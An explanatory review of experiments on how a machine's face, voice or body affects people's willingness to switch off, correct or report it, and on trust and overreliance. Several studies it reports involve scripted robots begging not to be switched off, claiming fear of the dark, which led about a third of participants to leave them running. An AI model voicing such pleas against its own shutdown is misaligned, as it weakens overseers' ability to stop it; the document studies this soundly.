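# How embodiment and realistic faces change human oversight of AI and trust in it

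## What do embodiment, trust and human oversight mean?

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability and willingness to shut it down, correct it or report it when it misbehaves. Embodiment is the form in which the system appears to that person, which may be text, a voice, an animated figure on a screen, or a machine in the room. Psychologists and roboticists have studied whether this form affects oversight, mostly in small laboratory experiments with robots. The question now also applies to AI assistants, many of which speak and some of which show a face.

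In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 volunteers each spent about ten minutes alone with a small talking robot. The volunteer planned a week of activities with it, holding up a card for each day, and then answered its either-or questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then said that the data needed saving and that the volunteer could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of the volunteers, the robot then said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of the dark that would follow.

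The loudspeaker message was an offer, so a volunteer who left the robot on wasn't disobeying anyone. The same scene would have tested oversight if the message had been an instruction or if the robot had been doing something dangerous.

### Shutting down, correcting and reporting

A shutdown fails when a person has orders, or good reason, to stop a system but leaves it running. Hesitation can be a partial failure, since the person may act too late. Horstmann and colleagues therefore recorded whether people tried to switch the robot off and how many seconds they waited first.

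Correcting means fixing a wrong output before it does harm. Suppose the robot had entered swimming for Tuesday when the volunteer had chosen Wednesday. The mistake would go uncorrected if the volunteer did not notice it, or noticed but let it stand out of politeness or doubt about who was right. The schedule would look the same either way, so an experimenter who saw only the schedule could not tell whether the volunteer had missed the mistake or been reluctant to correct it.

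Reporting means telling someone with power over the system, such as its operator, its manufacturer or a regulator. If a user tolerates a fault or works around it without reporting it, the next user meets the same fault. The volunteers in the switch-off experiment had little reason to report anything, because the researchers had told them the cameras in the room were there to check the robot for mistakes.

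People may be willing to switch a robot off but unable to do it without help. Among the volunteers who tried, 36 needed one attempt, 35 needed between two and seven, and eleven needed help from the experimenter. Horstmann and colleagues counted whether people tried, because they were interested in what people wanted to do. A test of whether factory staff can stop a machine in an emergency would have to count successes.

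### How such an experiment works

The robot in the room was a Nao, a doll-sized humanoid used in many of the experiments on switching off, obeying and correcting robots. It is made by Aldebaran Robotics, later SoftBank Robotics. It walks on two legs, has a head with eyes, two arms and hands, and can speak and gesture. Researchers can write its lines and movements in advance and trigger them from a computer.

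Horstmann and colleagues ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe acts by itself. The name comes from the man behind the curtain in the story. An experimenter in another room chose among the robot's scripted responses, while the volunteer believed that the experimenter could neither see nor hear the interaction. This method keeps the robot's behaviour much the same for everyone and lets researchers test abilities that the robot does not really have. But it depends on deception, and a volunteer who sees through it is no longer reacting to what they believe is an autonomous machine.

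The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four versions of the Nao robot and compared the groups, which is called a between-subjects design. The robot either chatted about itself or kept strictly to the task, and it either objected to being switched off or stayed silent. If each person had met every version, the objection would have been less surprising, because someone who had already switched off a silent robot could guess the purpose of the plea.

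The drawback is that the groups are small. Eighty-five people in four groups is about 21 per group. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on robots as coaches with ten per group. In groups this small, chance differences between people can hide a moderate effect or inflate a weak one, so a null result from one such study is poor evidence that an effect does not exist.

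### From text alone to a robot in the room

The simplest form of embodiment is text alone, as in a chatbot. A voice, such as that of Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, adds tone and timing and usually suggests an age and a sex. An avatar is an animated face or figure on a screen through which an AI system speaks, so the user also sees eyes, lips and expressions. A robot has a physical body and can move towards a person or pick things up. The same AI model can take several of these forms. For example, a multimodal assistant, which handles speech, images or video as well as text, may answer in writing at a desk and aloud in a car.

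Roboticists often use "embodiment" more narrowly. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) defines physical embodiment as existing as a material body in the user's surroundings and being able to act through that body, which conversational agents and screen interfaces cannot do. This definition combines having a body with physical presence, which means being in the same room as the person. Haring and colleagues separated the two by placing a robot coach beside some volunteers' desks and showing it to others by live video from the next room. The video group still saw a robot with a body, but did not share a room with it.

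### How human-likeness is scored

Human-likeness is how closely a machine's appearance, voice or behaviour resembles a person's. A widely used scale for appearance is the Anthropomorphic Robot Database (ABOT), which four researchers then at Brown University presented in 2018. It runs from 0 (not at all human-like) to 100 (indistinguishable from a person). According to Communications of the ACM, the team asked 98 people to rate how human-like 200 robots looked in photographs. It then asked more than 1,000 people which of 18 features, such as eyebrows or caterpillar tracks, each robot had, and built an algorithm that links the features to the ratings. Anyone can score a new robot by answering 18 questions about its appearance. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows can raise that to 30.1.

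The scores below come from that article, except for the Roomba's, which Haring and colleagues estimated for their own modified machine.

| Robot | Appearance | ABOT score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geminoid | Android copy of its maker, Hiroshi Ishiguro | 92.6 |
| Nao | Doll-sized humanoid on two legs | 45.9 |
| Pepper | Larger humanoid on wheels | 42.2 |
| Jibo | Tabletop digital assistant | 1.4 |
| Modified Roomba | Robot vacuum cleaner with a printed shell and a webcam | 0.37 |

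The Nao is routinely called humanoid, but it falls below the middle because its plastic shell has almost none of a person's surface features, such as skin, hair and clothing. *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, by Malle, one of ABOT's creators, sorts the features into three groups and scores each from 0 to 1. The Nao gets 0.97 for body parts such as arms and legs, 0.88 for facial features, and 0.04 for surface features.

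ABOT scores are based on photographs of robots against a white background, with no movement or indication of size. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at the University of Plymouth, objected that meeting a robot leaves a different impression from seeing its picture. The scores also leave out voice and behaviour, so a Nao scores 45.9 whether it begs to stay on or stands silent. A successor scale by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoSIP*, measures how far people believe a robot can take in information and respond to them, which is closer to what matters in an interaction. That scale is also based on images, using 300 of them.

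Human-likeness is a property of the machine, while anthropomorphism, animacy and social presence describe how a person perceives it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Animacy is the degree to which a machine seems alive, and social presence is the feeling of being with another social being. None of these follows automatically from how the machine looks. Horstmann and colleagues point out that people can see even plain geometric shapes as alive if the shapes move about a screen.

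### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well or mean well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "overtrust" for trusting a robot more than it merits.

Reliance and compliance are both behaviours. Reliance means acting on a system's output, and compliance means doing what a machine asks or orders. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A driver who follows a navigation system down a flooded road relies on it. A volunteer who leaves the Nao running because it begged complies with it, and may do so without trusting it at all. The reasons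 Horstmann's volunteers wrote down for leaving the robot on included pity, curiosity and fear of doing something wrong.

People can also report low trust in a machine and follow it anyway. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant by text message. For one group of 37, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, the assistant disagreed with whatever the student had first answered, and the student adopted its view 61% of the time. The same group later rated its reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

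That 61% overstates overreliance. The fifth question was one each student had felt unsure about, so the researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance, and the assistant's answer was right for roughly half of the participants. Still, students followed the assistant more often than chance would explain, even though they had just watched it fail four times and rated it poorly.

Students whose assistant had been right all four times rated it 4.1 and followed it 95% of the time, so attitude and behaviour moved in the same direction. But the link is too weak for one to substitute for the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 study, reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire scores and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account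 for, about 18%.

How much people rely on AI depends partly on circumstance as well as trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI, citing made-up facts and shallow reasoning, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but found them socially harder to approach. The same gap between trust and behavior appears with robots. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), people judged a home robot less trustworthy when it behaved erratically, but its faults made little difference to whether they carried out its unusual requests.

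Oversight consists of what people do, such as stopping a robot, so we can't determine from a questionnaire whether a lifelike form weakens it. People may take longer to stop a friendly-faced robot than a plain one without rating it as more trustworthy, or they may rate it as more trustworthy and still stop it just as fast.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Raees and Papangelis list automation bias among the causes of overreliance.

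For example, a clerk might check invoices with the help of an AI system. If the system marks a genuine invoice as fraudulent and the clerk rejects it without looking, that is a commission. If the system does not flag a forged invoice and the clerk approves it, but would have spotted the forgery when working alone, that is an omission. In an omission, the clerk receives no advice to doubt, and so has no particular moment at which to stop and think.

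Omissions are also harder to study, because an experiment that measures only how people respond to advice will miss them. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the assistant always argued for an answer, which the student could accept or reject, so the researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice. To count omissions, a researcher has to plant a fault that the machine doesn't mention, and find out how many people catch the same fault when working without the machine.

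The volunteer in front of the pleading Nao may be making neither kind of error. They may be quite sure that the robot feels nothing and know where the button is, yet still not want to press it. A reminder that machines make mistakes might help the clerk with the invoices, but there is no obvious reason it would help the volunteer, who is reluctant because of how the robot comes across, not because of a mistake it made.

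## Why would a face, voice or body change how people treat a machine?

Researchers have four main explanations for why people might hesitate to stop or overrule a lifelike machine. Switching it off may feel rude or cruel. The machine may also seem entitled to give orders, or too capable to need correcting. More than one explanation can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about when oversight fails.

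### The media equation

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers and television much as they treat other people. They attributed this to evolution. For most of human history only people talked or gave praise, so the brain came to respond to such social cues automatically, whether or not a person produced them.

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon wrote that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) explains that Nass and Moon distinguished this from anthropomorphism, by which they meant a deliberate belief that the machine has human characteristics. If they are right, someone who would feel rude interrupting a colleague will feel some of the same discomfort interrupting a talking robot. Reminding that person that the robot is only a machine won't help much, because they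 never believed otherwise.

The best-known evidence is an experiment on politeness by Nass and colleagues (1994). A computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. If the same holds for oversight, people would complain about a machine more freely to its operator than to the machine itself, so politeness should discourage them less from reporting problems than from correcting the machine directly.

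That experiment had only ten people per group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. (CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the name of Nass's research programme.) Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But the original sample was so small that its result may have been due to chance rather than novelty. Heyselaar also points out that today's students may have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both.

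In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) propose that some cues trigger social responses more strongly than others. They count a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape as primary cues, any one of which should be enough to trigger a social response. Language, motion, size and a machine-sounding voice are secondary cues, which work only some of the time. On this view, people could stop responding socially to a desktop computer that shows only text but still respond that way to a robot with a face. Lombard and Xu acknowledge that there isn't enough evidence to rank the cues one by one.

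Erel, Shem Tov and colleagues (2019), in *Robots are Always Social*, tested whether people can ignore a social cue when they have reason to. Their robot was a dome with a small ball that rolled over its surface, and it had no face, voice or limbs. In earlier work, people had read a roll to the front as welcoming and a roll to the back as unwelcoming. Twenty-four students watched videos of the robot and pressed one of two keys to show which way the ball had moved. They used the same keys to sort words as expressing willingness or unwillingness to interact. "Front" shared a key with "willing" in one round and with "unwilling" in another.

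Students who saw only a rolling ball were slower in the round where the pairing clashed with the social meaning, even though a ball's direction has no logical connection to willingness. They were slower both at classifying the movements and at sorting the words. A $100 reward for high performance did not remove the delay.

This is good evidence that the association is automatic, but it may not be specific to robots. People may link "forward" with "friendly" in general, and the experiment didn't test whether a moving arrow would have slowed them just as much. A delay in pressing a key also doesn't show that anyone would hesitate to stop the robot.

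Automatic politeness may also wear off. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which people became less polite during an interaction with an AI, and did so faster than with another person. A ten-minute laboratory session could therefore overstate how polite people are to a machine they use every day.

### Mind perception

Psychologists often divide the mind that people perceive in others into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Perceived experience matters most for moral concern. People may hesitate to switch off a machine that seems able to feel, because doing so can look like hurting it. This hesitation depends on people at least half believing that the machine can feel, so convincing them that it feels nothing should remove the hesitation.

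In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied perceived autonomy and sentience separately. They ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total, after three pilot studies with 374. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion could not act independently, or could not feel. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

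Both descriptions raised ratings of Corion's mind in every experiment that used them. Sentience raised them by about 45 points on a 100-point scale in the second experiment, and autonomy by about 28 in the first. The effects on moral consideration (whether AIs deserve respect and fair treatment) and on perceived threat (whether AIs may harm people) were less consistent:

| Experiment | People | What varied | Moral consideration | Perceived threat |
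| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Rose | Rose |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Rose on one of two measures | Rose |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Rose with sentience, and on one of two measures with autonomy | Rose with autonomy only |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Rose with each | Rose with autonomy only |

Moral consideration also changed much less than perceived mind did. In the first two experiments, moral consideration changed by at most about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. So people can accept that a fictional AI has feelings without becoming much more concerned about how AIs are treated.

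People may see an AI that seems to act by itself as more deserving of respect and also as more dangerous, which would give them a reason to shut it down. But Corion had no face or voice, and nobody had to decide whether to switch it off.

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people a video of someone abusing a six-legged robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. People reported more anger over the two-legged robot (4.19 on average) and the humanoid (4.12) than over the six-legged one (3.04). The robot's shape may not account for the whole difference, because the abuse also varied. The person broke the six-legged robot's legs one by one and kicked and pushed the two-legged robot, while the humanoid's video included taunts.

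One viewer of the six-legged robot said it had no feelings but "it made me feel a bit sad for some reason". That response fits the media equation better than mind perception, because the viewer felt sympathy for the robot while believing it had no feelings.

People may also see more of a mind in a machine because of how others describe it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 470 people to see either no video or a short one presenting language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47). An average of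 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so the video mostly made people a little less sure that language models feel nothing.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added eight factual questions. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it did not make people rely on the system more. They agreed with it 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video. People who watched the machine video, however, were more likely to reject self-contradictory answers.

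This is a problem for any argument that people will stop checking a machine simply because they see a mind in it. Seeing a mind may affect people's willingness to shut a system down more than their willingness to correct its factual errors, because shutting it down could seem to hurt it and correcting it would not.

### Authority

People learn to defer to bosses, doctors and other experts. They may also defer somewhat to a machine that looks or sounds like one of them, and fail to overrule it because it seems to be in charge or to know better. A small, childlike robot should have much less of this effect.

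Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. Someone who feels less responsible may be slower to step in, although people can feel less responsible and still act.

Direct tests of authority have found the opposite. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had Pepper, the wheeled humanoid, suggest answers to difficult memory and attention tasks. The study had 32 volunteers, according to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*. Pepper played the researcher running the session for some volunteers, and helped a person run it for others. Pepper was more persuasive as a helper. Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or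 may feel threatened by one.

The authority role reduced Pepper's influence but didn't eliminate it. By the end, most people in the authority group had changed answers to follow its hints, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* Pepper looked the same in both roles, so the experiment can't show whether a more human-like robot would have had more authority.

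People also treat height as a sign of authority and tend to comply more with someone tall. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic service table to 44 students who thought their experiment was over, with a tablet inviting them to answer up to 300 more questions. The students answered 132.9 questions on average when the table was 95 cm tall and 80.6 when it was 132 cm tall, and they felt more discomfort with the taller one. The result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and a table doesn't look like a person in authority. Still, the study gives a reason not to assume that whatever gives a person authority will do the same for a machine.

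A robot's authority may instead come from the people around it. *Authoritative Robots* argues that robots in such experiments usually get their authority from a human, such as the experimenter who introduces them or a famous professor whom an android was built to resemble. If so, a robot in a hospital might have the hospital's authority whatever its face looked like.

### Expectation

A human-like appearance may lead people to expect human-like competence. They would then trust a lifelike machine more at the start and lose more trust when it failed. This is the only one of the four explanations in which a lifelike form could improve oversight, because people would watch the machine more closely after its first obvious mistake. Until they noticed a mistake, they would check too little.

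The evidence here is thin. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, people who had seen the companion video rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.83 if they had not yet used the unreliable system and 5.41 if they had. Among people who had seen the tool video, ratings fell at least as much, from 5.33 to 4.79, so any disappointment wasn't specific to a human-like description. The ratings also measure perceived ability, which is not quite the same as trust.

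Horstmann and colleagues use expectation to explain a different result. Volunteers hesitated longest to switch off a robot that had been strictly businesslike until it suddenly begged to stay on. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had formed. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, which they had not predicted, so another experiment would need to test it. If they are right, unexpected behavior can also delay a shutdown, because people stop to work out what is happening.

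Even then, people might trust a machine less without acting differently, as happened with the faulty home robot in the study by Salem and colleagues.

### Aversion to machines

However, people often dislike machines and care less about them than about other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people treat a human partner and an artificial one that performs equally well. People shared less with the artificial partner, felt less guilt towards it, and found it less likeable and less competent. Yet they trusted it and relied on it about as much as they did a human partner.

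People who feel little guilt towards a machine should find it easier to switch off, which helps oversight. But they may still follow its bad advice as readily as a person's, which weakens oversight.

Horstmann and colleagues illustrate the difference in moral weight between robots and humans with an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues. It repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells people to give a learner electric shocks, but used a robot as the learner. Every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human. Many felt sorry for the robot while they did it, which suggests that sympathy doesn't always stop people from causing harm, at least when a person in authority is giving the instructions.

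*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments which suggest that this gap will not close as robots become more lifelike. In one, 204 people saw a photograph of either a person or one of today's human-like robots. Some of those who saw the person were told that it was an advanced robot, and they felt less comfortable about interacting with it than those who knew it was human. In another, people who read that robots would do hazardous work became less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed, and showed less moral concern for them.

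The hazardous-work result complicates the mind-perception explanation. People may judge how much a machine can feel partly by what they want to do with it. An operator who has to shut down a lifelike robot every evening might come to see less of a mind in it. But the result comes from people's reactions to imagined robots.

The review by Zhou and colleagues also compares machines with people, but the question for oversight is whether people treat a lifelike machine more gently than a plain one. People can give every robot less moral weight than a human and still find it harder to switch off a robot with a face than one without.

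### Where the explanations predict different results

| Explanation | Oversight should fail most when | Oversight should improve when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media equation | The machine has a face, human voice or gestures, whatever people believe about it | People can act without facing it, for instance by reporting it from another computer |
| Mind perception | The machine seems able to suffer | People become sure that it feels nothing |
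| Authority | The machine looks like an expert, or someone has put it in charge | People know that they outrank it |
| Expectation | A lifelike machine has not yet made an obvious mistake | It makes one |

Suppose a small robot begs for its life. The mind perception explanation predicts that people will hesitate to switch it off, while the authority explanation gives no reason to expect this. The predictions are reversed for a robot that calmly gives orders. If people hesitate to switch off either robot, the media equation becomes more plausible, since both robots talk.

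When a lifelike robot makes an obvious mistake, people may correct it sooner than they would a plain robot that makes the same mistake, because it broke their expectations, or later, out of politeness, depending on which effect is stronger. The two effects could also cancel out, so an experiment that finds no difference between the robots would not rule out either.

Asking people why they acted as they did is only partly informative. Pity for a robot suggests mind perception, and fear of breaking a rule suggests authority. But people may not be aware of a mindless response. The students in the experiment by Faber and colleagues said they answered the questions because they were curious or wanted to help, and none mentioned the height of the table.

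## Are people reluctant to switch off a robot?

Most people switch a robot off when asked to, even if it begs to stay on, but they can take a while to do it. In the two experiments that report figures for a Nao robot that pleaded, about three in ten people left it running. Only one experiment also tested a silent robot for comparison, so the evidence that the plea itself affected people's decisions comes mainly from that experiment's 85 volunteers.

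### Hesitating over the iCat

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, used the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot that can move its eyebrows, eyelids, mouth and head. They copied the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL sings the song quoted in the title while an astronaut disconnects it. As participants turned a dial to switch the robot off, its speech slowed, and it sped up again if they turned the dial back.

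Before that, each participant spent eight minutes working with the robot on Mastermind, a puzzle about guessing a hidden combination of colours. The robot gave some people good suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn. An instruction sheet had warned everyone that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told the participant over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and it immediately began to beg. Nobody pressed the participants further, and they were free to leave it on.

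All 38 people in the analysis switched it off. They differed in how long they took, on average:

| Robot's suggestions | Insistent robot | Agreeable robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The 34.5-second average comes from only eight people, whose times varied widely (standard deviation 23.1 seconds). A 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that would fit the data, runs from about 15 to 54 seconds. The effect of good suggestions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the effect of agreeableness was somewhat clearer (p = 0.015). Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results.

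The measured time ran from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", so it included time that the robot spent begging. Someone who let a polite robot finish its sentence would count as hesitating. Every group heard the robot beg and received the warning about its memory, so the effect of either can't be estimated from this experiment. People might also pause before permanently deleting a useful program, even if they didn't think it was alive.

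Bartneck and colleagues took hesitation to switch a robot off as a sign that people saw it as alive to some degree, reasoning that switching it off wouldn't matter to them otherwise. But they didn't ask participants whether the robot seemed alive. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, call this interpretation speculative and note that a later paper acknowledged this.

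Riddoch and Cross interviewed people straight after asking them to hit a robot, to find out what people think about while they hesitate. The 65 interviewees, aged 18 to 83, had first spent about ten minutes with a Pepper robot, drawing it, watching it mime playing the saxophone, and telling it what to put on a shopping list. The experimenter later handed them safety goggles and a mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head, adding that it was shatterproof and easy to repair. When a participant stood up to do so, the experimenter took the mallet back and asked what they had been thinking.

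Some participants felt sorry for the robot. Others worried about its cost, had doubts about the mallet, needed time to take in the instruction, or felt pressure from the experimenter's authority. Hitting a robot is more alarming than turning a dial, so worries about cost probably mattered more here than they would with an off switch. Even so, a long pause alone doesn't show that someone pities a robot.

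### The effect of a plea

Horstmann and colleagues included a robot that stayed silent, a comparison missing from Bartneck's experiment. Thirteen of the 43 volunteers who heard the plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it.

That is 30.2% against 2.4%, a difference of about 28 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is

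√(0.302 × 0.698 / 43 + 0.024 × 0.976 / 42) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an approximate 95% interval of 13 to 42 points. The formula is shaky when one group contains a single case, but Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives almost the same range (13 to 43).

The plea almost certainly swayed some people, but the share may be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five. Thirty of the people who heard it still tried to switch the robot off.

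The volunteers were randomly assigned to hear the plea or not, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the plea was unexpected, and it combined a request, a claim to be afraid and a hint that the darkness might be permanent. Any of these could have influenced people, and a robot could also make a request or claim to be afraid when given an order unrelated to its own shutdown.

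Because switching off was optional, the 28-point difference doesn't measure how many people would disobey an instruction. It is less clear how the volunteers understood the loudspeaker message. Horstmann and colleagues asked them afterwards to rate it from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), and the average was 2.9. Some of the 13 may have believed they were going against the experimenter's wishes.

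The robot's conversational style mattered much less than the plea. The friendly version claimed, for example, to have eaten a pizza as big as itself, while the businesslike version confirmed each answer and moved on. Style made no significant difference to whether people switched the robot off (p = 0.24), and there was no sign that the plea worked better after a friendly chat (p = 0.46). However, the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

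People liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision. However, they didn't hesitate for longer. People may find a likeable robot more unpleasant to switch off and still be no less likely to do it.

This result is less of a problem for the media equation than it might seem, because both versions of the robot had a face, a voice and gestures. According to Lombard and Xu, any one of these should be enough to trigger a social response. A fairer test would compare the robot with an ordinary device that has an off switch, which Horstmann and colleagues suggest as a future experiment.

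Among people who did try to switch the robot off, the average delay was as follows:

| Robot's conversation | Silent robot | Pleading robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Businesslike | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The standard deviation for the businesslike robot that pleaded was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very long pauses probably pulled the average up. Timing in this study started only after the robot finished speaking, so these times are not comparable with those for the iCat. They also leave out everyone who never reached for the button. If those people were the most reluctant, the averages for the pleading robot understate people's reluctance.

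People with more favourable attitudes towards robots took longer to switch the robot off when it pleaded, but those with strongly negative attitudes took about as long whether or not it pleaded.

### When a person has said to switch it off

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested whether a robot's plea would stop people from following a direct human instruction. They recruited 106 students with no personal experience of humanoid robots and told each one in advance to switch the Nao off after a short task, usually a kind of board game in which the robot had to cross a table of 21 tiles. When the student went to switch it off, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33%) did not switch it off.

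This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a failure of oversight, because the person in charge had given a clear instruction. But not all of the 35 were defying it, because the researchers counted students who said they did not know what to do as well as those who told the experimenter they did not want to switch the robot off. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured the undecided students that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. The description of the procedure suggests that the robot ended up off in every case.

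In a workplace, checking with a supervisor before shutting a machine down causes a delay, perhaps a sensible one, but is hardly a refusal. A summary of the doctoral thesis based on the experiment, Őrsi (2024), *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, describes the same students more starkly, as having obeyed the robot against a human command. Neither account gives separate figures for students who refused outright and students who asked for help.

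The robot pleaded in every condition of the experiment, including the one the researchers called a control, which differed only in the task. Attributing the 33% to the plea therefore requires assuming that nearly everyone would have switched off a robot that didn't plead. That is plausible, since 41 of Horstmann's 42 volunteers tried to do so when they merely had permission, but that evidence comes from a different experiment.

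Őrsi and colleagues varied the student's rank. Some students were the robot's superior and allowed or forbade each of its moves. Others were its equal. In that group, student and robot each had a route to complete, and each controlled the other's moves. In the control group, the student just described a route aloud, and neither side controlled the other. The researchers expected people to give in more often to a robot that was their equal than to one that was their subordinate.

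Among superiors, 29% left the robot on, compared with 34% of equals and 36% of the control group, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.78). With only 33 to 38 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of rank large enough to matter in practice. The gap between equals and superiors was about 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 27 points in the expected direction to 16 points in the other.

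Rank did affect how long people took to decide. Superiors who switched the robot off did so faster, and those who left it on took longer. The researchers suggest that people who had been in charge found it harder to accept that the robot could control them. On this evidence, outranking a robot may speed up a shutdown, but it doesn't reliably stop people from giving in.

Őrsi reports average pauses ranging from 8.8 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 in the slowest. Őrsi takes this to mean that the plea distracted people more than it did in Horstmann's experiment, where the slowest group averaged 14.4 seconds. But the two sets of times measure different things, because Őrsi included people who left the robot on and Horstmann and colleagues did not. The Nao also spoke English, a foreign language for the Hungarian students, which may have slowed them down.

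The findings on attitudes are mixed. In a direct comparison, students who left the robot on were not significantly less negative about robots than those who switched it off (p = 0.39). In a statistical model that also included tension and comfort, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67. But the researchers chose that model after the largest one was not significant and they had tried several others, and a search like this can easily turn up relationships that don't appear in new data.

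In the same model, students who felt more tension about the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. But the tension may not have caused the decision, because students rated their tension after deciding. One of the statements they rated was about finding it hard to choose between listening to the Nao and listening to the experimenter, and a student who had just left the robot on would have an obvious reason to agree with that.

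The two Nao experiments were too alike to support Őrsi's conclusion that about a third of people will give in whatever the context. Their rates were close, 30% and 33%, but both used the same make of robot, nearly the same plea, and students in their early twenties. The iCat also begged, yet all 38 people switched it off. If 30% of people would leave any pleading robot on, the chance of that result would be about one in a million. The iCat experiment differed from the other two in too many ways to tell why its result was different. The robot was less human-like, the instruction came immediately before the plea, and no experimenter was in the room for people to ask.

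*Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (Spatola, 2019) examined whether people's beliefs about the mind affect their willingness to switch off a robot. Here too, a person asked participants to switch off a Nao robot while it protested. According to Őrsi and colleagues' summary, people who believed that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch the robot off and had more negative attitudes towards robots. People who saw the mind as the result of processes that a robot could in principle carry out were more inclined to leave it on.

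This fits the mind-perception explanation, since someone who thinks no machine could have a mind should have less to feel guilty about. But Őrsi and colleagues note that Spatola reported relationships between variables, not how many people switched the robot off, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was. Experimenters also can't assign people their beliefs about the mind, so a general dislike of robots could lead someone both to deny that machines can have minds and to switch them off.

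### A robot arm that went limp

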